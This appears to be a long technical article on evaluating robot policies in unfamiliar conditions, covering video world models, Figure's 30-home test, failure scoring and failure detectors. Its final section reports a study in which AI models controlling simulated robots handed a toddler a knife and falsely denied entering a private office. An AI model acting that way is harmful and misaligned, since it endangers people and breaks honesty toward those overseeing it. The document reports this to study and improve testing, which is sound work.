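Better image editing might not help much. When the researchers ran the detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited ones. They had only about 20 real photographs per condition, so the comparison is noisy, but it suggests that the errors come mainly from using how unusual a scene looks to predict whether the robot will fail.

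RoboART also can't predict the effect of changes that don't show in the first image, such as a heavier object or someone taking a plate away halfway through. Editing the lighting doesn't change the shadows properly, and the edits to different camera views don't always match.

The predictions can also guide training. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue light, a blue table and the new table height. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, for which they had recorded nothing new. These gains are large, but the experiment had no comparison policy trained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the improvement might have come from adding any varied data.

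### Generating the whole trial as video

A video model trained on robot recordings can predict what the cameras will show after a given movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used one for robustness tests in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They started from Veo 2, a general video generator, and trained it further on robot data. A trial works like this:

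1. The model receives the first images from the robot's four cameras. To test a change, an image editor alters the overhead view, and another version of Veo generates matching images for the other three.
2. The policy receives these images and the instruction and outputs its next movements.
3. The video model generates the frames that should follow from those movements.
4. The policy receives the new frames and continues, for eight seconds in all.
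5. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Unlike RoboART, this method lets a small error grow into a failure, as it would in a real trial. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately.

They then tested one policy with coloured tablecloths, small and large soft toys as distractors, and unfamiliar objects to pick up. The model correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the tablecloths more and the unfamiliar objects most. The MMRV was 0.06 and r was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for many failures. When told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, for example, the robot went for a familiar banana. But the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the model was better at ranking the conditions by difficulty than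 at predicting success rates.

Other video models make the opposite error and show tasks as easier than they are. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, and the baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed a successful grasp when the gripper had missed. Extra training reduced the baseline's average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but this was measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot. Because the errors go in both directions, no single correction will work for all video models.

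Agreement also tends to be worse in unfamiliar situations, where a robustness tester needs it most. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, with utensils going in one bin and rubbish in another. For policies doing this task, r was 0.984 and the MMRV was 0.022. When the two destinations were swapped, r fell to 0.870 and the MMRV rose to 0.171, although the objects, room and basic movements stayed the same.

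These correlations are less impressive than they look. Tseng and colleagues scored each policy on choosing the right object and destination, lifting the object, and placing it, then calculated a single correlation across all three scores. Placing was always harder than lifting, and lifting was harder than choosing correctly, so a predictor that gave every policy the same three average scores would reach an r of 0.79 on the original task and 0.74 on the swapped one, even though it couldn't tell the policies apart. The reported result for the original task is still far better than that, but the 0.870 for the swapped task is a much smaller improvement. Tseng and colleagues also describe r as a measure of absolute calibration, but the four-policy example shows that it isn't.

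Their most useful idea for testers is a built-in check, in which the same model works backwards from the generated frames to estimate which movements would have produced them. If these differ too much from the policy's commands, the software stops the trial before the video drifts further. Without this check, the overall r fell from 0.929 to 0.871. Tseng and colleagues also checked whether each generated trial failed in the same way as its real counterpart, a stricter test than matching the success rate.

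The videos can be wrong in ways a viewer may not notice. In one Veo trial, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects is especially hard to generate. Small errors also build up, because the model bases each new segment on its own earlier output. Ma and colleagues studied 324,000 generated segments, with 20 to 30 in a complete trial, and found that models that produced convincing short clips often failed over longer periods. On some standard measures of video quality, a video in which nothing moved could score well for its stable background, even though it followed none of the commands.

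One way to test a video model is to feed it the recorded movements from real failed trials and count how many it shows as successes. The trials should include failures under the kinds of change the tester wants to study. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model that passes with familiar policies may still misrank a policy that behaves differently or happens to exploit a flaw in the video.

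Speed is also a limitation. Tseng and colleagues' model takes 2.3 seconds on a high-end processor to generate a segment, and the policy uses 1.6 seconds of that segment. A 20-second trial therefore takes about half a minute to simulate. But many trials can run at once, and nobody has to put the objects back.

### Searching for the worst conditions

Once predictions take little effort, software can search for conditions that make the robot fail instead of working through a fixed list. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching in several rounds, though they have not yet built such a search. For the table-clearing robot, the software might start with 50 random combinations of light, table height and clutter from the operating range. It would predict the success rate for each, keep the ten worst, vary those slightly, and repeat. Liao and colleagues' method, by contrast, estimates performance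 across the whole range.

The Veo team looked for dangerous behaviour with a simpler method. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and used a language model to remove the unsuitable ones. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot behaved the same way when the team staged these scenes with real props. Such cases are worth finding even if they are rare, because a single one can injure someone. But the team did not report how many generated scenes led to unsafe behaviour, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

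Even a complete count would not give the robot's failure rate at a site, because a search seeks out bad conditions regardless of how common they are. The overall failure rate weights each condition by its share of the jobs:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of jobs × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose 95% of jobs take place in ordinary conditions, where the robot fails 5% of the time. Another 4% are in dim light, where it fails 20% of the time, and 1% combine dim light with a low table, where it fails 90% of the time. The overall failure rate is 4.75% + 0.8% + 0.9%, or about 6.5%, but a search for failures would find the combination where the robot fails 90% of the time.

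The worst prediction is also likely to be too pessimistic, since a search picks out errors in the substitute along with real weaknesses in the robot. Suppose 100 changes are all harmless and the robot succeeds 65% of the time under each. If the predictions miss by 19 percentage points on average, with independent and normally distributed errors, the lowest of the 100 will typically be about 5%, even though the robot has no weakness there. With a video model, the search may find scenes that the model generates poorly instead of scenes where the robot would fail.

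The conditions at the top of the list therefore need new physical trials. A few conditions that the substitute rated as harmless are also worth testing, including some that the cameras can't detect, such as a heavier cup. If the robot fails under one of those, the tester can't rely on the substitute when it rates similar changes as harmless.

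## Testing in homes and rooms the robot has never seen

Unlike a search for weaknesses, testing a robot in real homes can show how often it will fail in customers' homes, if the test homes are a fair sample of them. In a fair sample, dim bedrooms, low beds and heavy duvets appear about as often as they do for customers, and in realistic combinations.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the furniture, bed height, towels, lighting, floor and room size all change at once when a robot enters a new home. Testing one change at a time can't reproduce this, because many of the differences are related. In a small bedroom, for example, the bed is more likely to stand against a wall, so the robot can reach only one side.

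As with RoboArena's comparisons, the drawback is the difficulty of isolating the cause of a failure. If a robot can't make an unusually high bed with a heavy duvet in weak light, the best time to find out why is while the robot is still in the home. The tester can repeat the trial a few times, bring in a brighter lamp, and then swap the duvet for one the robot has handled before.

A home is held out if none of the training data comes from it. Developers therefore have to divide their data by home rather than by recording. If they train on 90% of the recordings from every kitchen and test on the rest, every test kitchen is also in the training data.

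### Figure's 30 rented homes

The largest recent test of this kind is Figure's evaluation of Helix 2.5, which produced the 56% result mentioned earlier. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was running tasks there "without any new training". Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had learned from data recorded in the places where it would later work.

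The robot had three tasks. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules before the test began:

| Task | Needed for success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | All four towels in a basket, each folded with its corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
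| Make the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Each task had its own policy, which stayed the same in all 30 homes. Figure did not use results from the test homes to choose between saved versions of a policy.

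The robot worked with the sofas, beds and tables already in each home, while Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed. They followed the same procedure for every policy but, unlike Toyota's operators, did not recreate exact starting positions. Some trials were therefore easier than others by chance, though these differences should mostly average out over 140 trials per task.

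Figure also tested a second policy for each task, with the same design and task training but no pretraining on the company's videos of people. The evaluations were blind. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from Figure's chart:

| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy the living room | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
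| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the policies without pretraining, but the counts come to 8.3%. This discrepancy hardly matters next to the 48-point gap, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The strict scoring rule explains part of the size of that gap. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with each of 14 toys, and each outcome is independent of the others, a 40% success rate for the whole task means about 94% per toy, and the 5% rate without pretraining means about 81%. A 13-point improvement per toy thus becomes an eightfold improvement on the whole task. The whole-task rate is the right measure for a customer who wants a tidy room, but the ratio between the two rates would be smaller with five toys and larger with thirty.

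Adcock also posted four hours of footage, much more than a highlight reel. The footage can't show all 420 trials at normal speed, though, because four hours allows only about 34 seconds per trial.

Figure also stressed that it had recorded successes in each of the 30 homes, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with an average of 14 trials per home, a robot with a 20% success rate in a given home would still have a 96% chance of succeeding there at least once. The success rate in the worst few homes would be more informative.

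### What "zero-shot" covers

Figure uses "zero-shot" to mean that the homes and objects were new to the robot. It had already learned to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds from data recorded elsewhere, so the test doesn't show that it can do a household task it has never trained on.

The claim that the test objects were new also has a limit. An AI model, and then a person, checked that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the task data. The published descriptions don't include a similar check of the pretraining data, a huge collection of videos called Index. Those videos may show some of the same items, since the people who contributed to Index may own them.

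Figure says that none of the three tasks makes up more than 1.90% of Index. Infobae concludes from this that the result doesn't depend on one task being overrepresented, but a small share of a huge dataset can still contain many hours of a task. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that the company receives 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. If 1.9% of one day's uploads showed people folding towels, that would be more than 800 hours. Figure filters the videos before training, so the real amount is unknown, but it could easily be larger than most robot datasets.

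This affects the explanation for the result but doesn't undermine the result itself, since a customer has no reason to care where the robot learned to fold towels. The test shows that pretraining on human videos helps a robot work in unfamiliar homes, but it doesn't show whether the robot would do as well with a task that is rare in those videos.

The homes may also have been easier than average. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 wrote that the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats (*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026). 爱范儿 suggested that rented homes might lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego bricks on the carpet and charging cables between the sofa cushions. The 56% is therefore an estimate for rental homes like these in one region. It could be too high for a family home with three children, and more trials in similar rentals would not reveal this.

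### How much does the unfamiliar home matter?

极客公园 reports that two competitors criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that a 56% success rate means the robot fails nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, said the numbers prove that Figure's imitation learning does not generalise.

Zhao's point follows directly from the results, but Ensslen's doesn't, because the robot may be unreliable everywhere, not just in unfamiliar homes. To find out, a tester needs the same policy's success rate in a home where it has trained. If that rate were 60%, the rate in unfamiliar homes would be only four points lower, and Figure's main problem would be overall reliability. If it were 95%, the gap would be 39 points, and Ensslen would have a strong case.

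Figure's closest comparison is with Helix 02. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Helix 2.5 had a success rate comparable to that of a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the site where it was tested, and needed only half as much data for the same task. This is useful to anyone paying for data collection. But Helix 02 is an older model with different pretraining. If Helix 2.5 is better in general, it could match the score Helix 02 got in a familiar place and still do much worse in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones.

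Physical Intelligence, which makes the π series of models, used a better control for π0.5 in 2025. It trained several versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes, then tested them in places not covered by this data. It also trained a control version whose training data included the test environment. Performance in the unfamiliar places rose with the number of training homes, and at about 100 homes it came close to the control's.

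Both policies in this comparison have the same design and attempt the same tasks in the same rooms, so the gap between their results mainly measures how much unfamiliar rooms lower performance. When the gap is small, data from more homes can't help much with these tasks, and the developer should look for other causes of the remaining failures. A gap that stays large would suggest that the training homes aren't yet varied enough.

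The control requires data from the test home, and if that data gets into the main policy's training set by mistake, the home is no longer held out. It is safest to finish a full round of trials with the main policy before recording any demonstrations, then train the control and return for a second round in which the two policies alternate.

### Which training data helps in a new place

Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. Physical Intelligence removed some of these sources one at a time and measured the robot's success at full cleaning jobs and at moving unfamiliar objects named in the instruction.

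| Success, % | Cleaning jobs | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from other types of robot | 67 | 49 |
| Without data from other robots in many different places | 57 | 31 |

Removing the web data lowered success by one point on the cleaning jobs but by 20 points with unfamiliar objects. A developer who ran only the cleaning jobs might therefore have dropped the web data as useless. Data from many different places mattered most in both tests, even though it came from other robots.

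Moving one named object is simpler than cleaning a room, so the two columns have different baselines and scores can be compared only within a column. The 94% in the top row therefore does not mean that unfamiliar objects made the robot more reliable. These scores also include partial credit, so they are not comparable with Figure's 56%.

Physical Intelligence also recorded how often the robot did what the instruction asked, whether or not it succeeded. When trained without the data from many places, the robot followed the instruction with unfamiliar objects 33% of the time and succeeded 31% of the time, so almost all its failures came from going for the wrong object or place rather than from clumsy handling. Without the laboratory data, the figures were 67% and 49%, so handling was a problem too. Recording whether the robot follows the instruction takes little extra work, and it helps narrow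 down the cause of a failure in a new home without a separate experiment.

### New tasks and new robots

The company's next model was tested on more than unseen homes and objects. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, and put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a kind of appliance that was new to it.

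Each of these claims needs a different baseline. When the robot is new to the task, there is no earlier success rate to compare with. For the T-shirt, the researchers compared the model with expert operators who steered the same robot by remote control, and it matched their first attempts. This comparison shows whether the robot's arms and grippers can do the job. If skilled people also fail half the time, we can learn little about the policy from a 50% success rate.

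In the air fryer example, a person coached the robot by telling it each step in words. A coached trial tests whether the robot can carry out unfamiliar steps, but the person does the planning. Researchers can then use the recorded coaching to train the part of the system that plans the steps, so that the robot does the whole job alone, but by then the task is no longer new. Testers should report coached, retrained and unaided trials separately, because "it can use an air fryer" could refer to any of them.

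Before accepting a zero-shot claim, it is worth asking about the place, the objects, the task and the robot separately:

| | Place | Objects | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | New | Absent from the task data | Trained elsewhere |
| π0.5, object test | New | New | Trained elsewhere |
| π0.7, T-shirt | Not the point of the test | Familiar kind | New to this robot, trained on others |
| π0.7, air fryer | Not the point of the test | New appliance | New, with coaching |

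### A simulated humanoid in new scenes

General-purpose language models have no robot demonstrations from which a tester could exclude a home. The tester can instead let them practice in some scenes and test them in others. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) does this with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands.

For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice trials, each in a different scene. It can write notes and code as it goes, and it keeps only these files. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a fresh copy of the files, so it can't learn from one test scene to the next. The room, lighting, layout and props change, as do details of the task, such as the melody to play on a toy piano.

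GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test trials, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Chance would not easily explain Astra's lead, but it could easily explain the two-trial difference between Fable and Sol.

Success rates differed greatly between tasks. Astra succeeded in all 30 trials with the piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, but in only 31 of 70 trials on the other seven tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials.

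The 61% doesn't measure robustness to new scenes, because every practice and test trial takes place in a different scene, which leaves no success rate in a familiar scene to compare it with. Astra's 39 failures could all be due to the difficulty of the tasks, and the laundry result suggests that many of them are. The perfect scores are easier to interpret, because unfamiliarity can't have hurt a model much if it succeeded in ten out of ten new scenes.

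A baseline would be easy to add in a simulator. After practice, Astra could attempt the task again in the five practice scenes, with the same notes. The melody or chess puzzle would have to change so that Astra couldn't copy the answer from its notes. A success rate of 65% in these familiar scenes would mean that new rooms hardly matter, while 90% would mean that the notes depend heavily on the rooms where Astra wrote them. A third set of trials without notes would show how much the practice helped.

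### Why 420 trials can count as 117

Trials in the same home are not independent, so the usual margin of error is too small. If the robot can't get between the bed and the wall, it will probably fail to make that bed every time, so repeating the trial adds little information.

Statisticians describe this with a within-home correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the home makes no difference, and 1 if all the trials in a home end the same way. With m trials in each home, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is:

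effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Figure ran 420 trials in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. If ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, and the 420 trials would provide about as much information as 117 independent trials. The 95% margin of error around the 56% success rate would grow from about 5 percentage points to 9.

The correlation is easier to judge as a spread between homes. If p is the average success rate and σ is the standard deviation of the homes' true success rates, then:

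ρ = σ² / [p × (1 − p)]

| ρ | Spread between homes (σ) | Effective trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 420 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 255 | ±6.1 points |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 117 | ±9.0 points |
| 0.5 | 35 points | 56 | ±13.0 points |

These values of ρ are assumptions. Figure's chart gives totals for each task but not for each home, so readers can't calculate the real value. The calculation is also simplified, because each home's trials covered three tasks with three different policies. A high bed might ruin every attempt to make the bed without affecting the trials with towels.

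The variation in results between homes gives a rough estimate of ρ. With 14 trials per home and an average of 56%, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 13 points if all the homes were equally hard. If ρ were 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 25 points.

Clustering matters less when policies are compared in the same homes. Figure tested its policies with and without pretraining in the same 30 homes, so a difficult home tends to lower both scores. The 48-point gap would be convincing even if the 420 trials provided only as much information as 30 independent ones.

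### More homes or more trials?

If the homes differ a lot, more trials in the same ones soon stop helping. This table again assumes an average success rate of 56% and a ρ of 0.2:

| Homes | Trials per home | Total trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 420 | ±14.4 points |
| 30 | 14 | 420 | ±9.0 points |
| 60 | 7 | 420 | ±7.0 points |
| 30 | 140 | 4,200 | ±8.0 points |

Spreading the same number of trials across 60 homes instead of 30 improves the estimate more than running ten times as many trials in the original 30.

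New homes cost more than new trials, though, because someone has to find them, transport the robot and set it up. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of trials per home:

m = √[(cost of a home / cost of a trial) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If adding a home costs as much as 25 trials and ρ is 0.2, the best number of trials per home is √(25 × 4) = 10. At the same ρ, Figure's average of 14 would be best if adding a home cost as much as 49 trials. The best number rises as ρ falls.

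A company that wants to sell the robot to the public should therefore spend most of its budget on testing in more homes, and choose homes like those of its customers. Thirty more Bay Area rentals would narrow the margin of error, but ten family homes with low ceilings, pets or toys on the stairs might reveal more about where the robot fails. If the company deliberately chooses homes that are harder than average, it should keep their results separate from the overall success rate.

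More trials in one place are better than trials in more places when the claim is about that place or when the tester wants to know why the robot failed there. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes an earlier Figure robot that moved more than 90,000 parts at one BMW plant over about 1,250 hours. For a robot with one job at one site, tests at 30 other factories would be mostly wasted, and the tester should cover different shifts, seasons and batches of parts. Similarly, for a family deciding whether to keep a robot, its success rate in their own bedroom matters more than its average over 30 others.

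## Testing what the robot does when it cannot cope

Any household robot will fail sometimes, even in a familiar bedroom, and the consequences depend on how it fails. Suppose two kitchen robots each fail in 20% of trials. When they fail, the first stops and leaves the pan on the stove, while the second drops a pan of hot oil on the floor. Only the first is fit for a kitchen, even though their success rates are identical.

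### Scoring how bad a failure is

A simple scheme is to classify each trial by the worst thing that happened in it:

| Outcome | Example with a hot pan |
|---|---|
| Success | The pan is on its stand and nothing else has changed |
| Request for help | The robot reports that it can't grip the handle, and waits |
| Harmless stop | The robot leaves the pan on the stove and moves its arm away |
| Wrong action | The robot moves a different pan |
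| Damage or danger | The robot drops the pan or swings it toward someone |

The worst event should decide the category because a robot can finish the job and still do harm on the way. In the plant-watering task that Artificial Analysis gave its simulated humanoid, a trial counts as a success if every pot gets at least 60 ml and no more than 20% of the water is spilled, so a robot could pour a fifth of the water on the floor and still succeed. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

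Stopping can be dangerous in some positions, such as when an arm is holding a hot pan above a child's head, so the tester has to judge the situation the robot leaves behind. A robot can also have a low rate of dangerous outcomes because it is clumsy. In the RoboHarm test, MolmoAct2 rarely completed the harmful tasks because it rarely completes any task.

This invented example compares two robots over 1,000 jobs:

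| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 900 | 800 | $0 |
| Request for help | 20 | 70 | $2 |
| Harmless stop | 40 | 120 | $5 |
| Wrong action | 30 | 9 | $10 |
| Damage | 10 | 1 | $200 |
| **Total cost of failures** | **$2,540** | **$1,030** | |

Robot A succeeds more often, but its failures cost about two and a half times as much. It would be the cheaper robot only if the average damage cost less than about $32. Money is a poor measure of injuries, so it makes more sense to set a maximum injury rate and reject any robot that exceeds it, however often it succeeds.

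Severe failures are usually rare, which makes them easy to miss. Robot A causes damage in 1% of jobs, so a test of 100 trials would have a 37% chance of showing no damage. A tester worried about dropped pans should therefore run extra trials where drops are likely, such as with a greasy handle or a crowded stove, and report those results in a separate table.

### Detectors that run alongside the policy

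Robot B can stop or ask for help only if it has some sign that the job is going wrong. Many developers add a failure detector, a program that runs alongside the policy and computes a score throughout the trial. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, back up or call someone. Some detectors measure how unusual the robot's inputs are while it is moving, using an approach much like the method that predicts failures from edited photographs.

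*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a failure detector called FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successes. This is convenient because failures vary so much. A simulated robot that had to put a square on a peg, for example, sometimes dropped the square early, sometimes dropped it late, and sometimes left it tilted.

The best version of FAIL-Detect trains a network to turn the camera features and joint readings from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. Familiar inputs produce outputs typical of that distribution, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce larger numbers. The score is the sum of the squared outputs.

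The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with and without bumping the camera by 10 cm partway through, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. In one real task, the robot had to fold a red towel. In some trials a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, and in others the towel started crumpled with an unfamiliar spatula beside it.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever version of the score did best in each setting, and a user would have to choose one in advance. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed failures and interrupted successes. A detector that catches 90% of failures and interrupts 42% of successes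 scores 74%, as does one that catches 58% and interrupts 10%.

*SAFE* (2025) uses the policy's internal numbers instead. Just before a VLA outputs a movement, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, and a small network learns from past successes and failures which lists tend to go with failure. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. On a real arm, *SAFE* recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of the detector's training.

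They measured how often the detector scored a failed trial higher than a successful one, which would be 50% of the time for a useless detector. The rate was 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on held-out ones. In simulation, it fell much less, from 81% to 78%. The researchers suspect that failures on the real tasks had less in common with each other.

They also controlled for trial length, which could make almost any detector look good. In LIBERO, a trial ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed trial runs until the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. The researchers therefore compared all the trials of a task at the same elapsed time, set by the shortest trial.

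Newer detectors use other signals. *OGAM* (2026) tracks how much weight the policy's attention gives each object in the image, and stops the robot if the pattern stays unusual for three seconds. In tests of four VLAs with reworded instructions, it detected 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful trials. For detected failures, the median time to a stop was 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the policy. Some of these samples are small. With OpenVLA-OFT, it detected 13 of 15 failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

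Sentinel, a system described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines two detectors. One checks whether each new movement plan agrees with the previous one, and it caught 99% of the failures in which a robot moved erratically while closing a box. The other is a vision-language model that checks video for a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress. Together they caught every failure, but false alarms rose to 13%. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needed two signals for reliable results across tasks, and one of the signals was better at catching a robot that keeps repeating the same attempt.

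Speed matters too, because an alarm is of little use after the damage is done. Xu and colleagues ran Sentinel's consistency check on their simulated tasks and found that it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. Sentinel's alarms typically came later than the average successful trial would have ended.

Published detection times are hard to compare because papers define them differently. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averages over only the failures that the detector catches, while *SAFE* counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the trial. If a detector catches half of all failures 5 seconds into a 20-second trial and misses the rest, its detection time is 5 seconds by the first definition and 12.5 seconds by the second.

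An early alarm can also be a false alarm that comes before an unrelated failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) handles this by having three people mark when each failure began and counting earlier alarms separately, not as detections.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise many false alarms if the robot usually succeeds. At the rates *OGAM* found for OpenVLA-OFT, a detector would catch 87% of failures and interrupt 4.3% of successful jobs. If the robot failed in 50 of 1,000 jobs, the detector would catch about 43 failures and interrupt about 41 good jobs, so nearly half of the alarms would be false. If the robot failed in only 10 jobs, more than 80% would be false, and its owner might soon start ignoring them. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) tries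 to reduce false alarms by passing each alarm to a vision-language model, which discards those caused by harmless oddities, such as an irrelevant change in the scene.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successes. Many developers set it by conformal prediction, a method that uses the scores from past successes to limit the rate of false alarms. With 49 successful calibration trials and a limit of 10%, it works like this:

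1. Record the highest score that the detector reached in each of the 49 trials.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of trials and α is the limit. Here k = 50 × 0.9 = 45.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the 45th smallest.

If a new successful trial is run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 50 when compared with the other 49. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 50, or 10%.

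Stricter limits need more calibration trials. The surgical study used 19 successful trials and a 5% limit, which gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold was the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 trials, k would still round up to 19, but there would be only 18 scores. A 1% limit needs at least 99 successful trials. FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* use a version in which the threshold changes during the trial, because the normal score changes as the task progresses.

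The 10% is an average over all the sets of 49 trials that the tester might have collected. With one particular set, the real false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 20%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 10% limit but catch only about 10% of failures. The detection rate must be measured in a separate test with many failed trials. The surgical study used 320, with 20 per type of failure in simulation and 10 on the real robot.

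The guarantee holds only under conditions like those of the calibration trials, which is its biggest gap for robustness testing. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, some detectors calibrated in the ordinary setting flagged most of the successful trials as failures once the towel or the starting scene changed. This may be partly because the robot was slower and jerkier in the new setting even when it succeeded. In simulation, though, the original thresholds still worked after the camera bump. The detectors in *SAFE* exceeded their false-alarm limits on unfamiliar tasks in three of five sets of tests.

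Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating in the new setting, but recalibration requires successful trials there, and a robot that has just arrived in a new home has none. The tester should therefore measure detection and false alarms again under each important change in the operating range, because quoting the limit from the original calibration would be misleading.

### Does the alarm do any good?

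An accurate detector can still make the robot perform worse if the response to its alarms is poor. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that testers should evaluate detectors together with the interventions they trigger.

*MOON* (2026) tests a simulated robot that follows written directions through a building. When a detector raises an alarm, the robot clears its memory and starts a recovery policy. Without this system, the robot failed in 666 of 1,839 trials. The detector raised an alarm in 375 of these failures (56%) and in 152 of the 1,173 successes (13.0%). This false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% limit, and the calibration trials came from different scenes than the test trials.

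The published percentages imply these effects among the trials with an alarm:

| Response to the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory | 109 | 76 | 33 |
| Clear the memory and use the recovery policy | 164 | 68 | 96 |

The alarms are the same in both rows, but the better response almost tripled the benefit. If more than about half of the alarms had been false, even the better response would have done more harm than good. A tester can measure the net effect on another robot by running it twice from each starting position, once with the response to alarms switched on and once with it off, and comparing the pairs.

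### When the right action changes

A failure detector detects signs that the robot is failing at its task, so it can miss novel situations in which the robot should not complete the task. For example, a detector trained on successful deliveries may raise no alarm when the robot smoothly hands a knife to a small child.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, which Anthropic published in December. They gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, each both as a written question about what to do and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot.

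The models nearly always gave helpful, honest and harmless answers in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these numbers don't show how often a robot would do such things in a real home. The comparison between the two forms is stronger evidence, because the situation stays the same while the model switches from answering a question to controlling a robot. It shows that a good score on written safety questions can greatly overstate how safely a model will act through a robot.

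The two examples also need different remedies. A model that fails to recognise that it is handing something to a toddler needs better perception. That would not fix the false denials, because in those runs the model had at least tentatively recognised what it had done.

A tester can separate such causes by adding an intermediate condition in which the model sees the robot's camera images but only has to describe the scene and propose an action. If it overlooks the child here, the problem is perception. If it describes the scene correctly and proposes a safe action, but then brings the knife when it controls the robot, the cause must lie in the control, for example in losing track of the scene over many steps.

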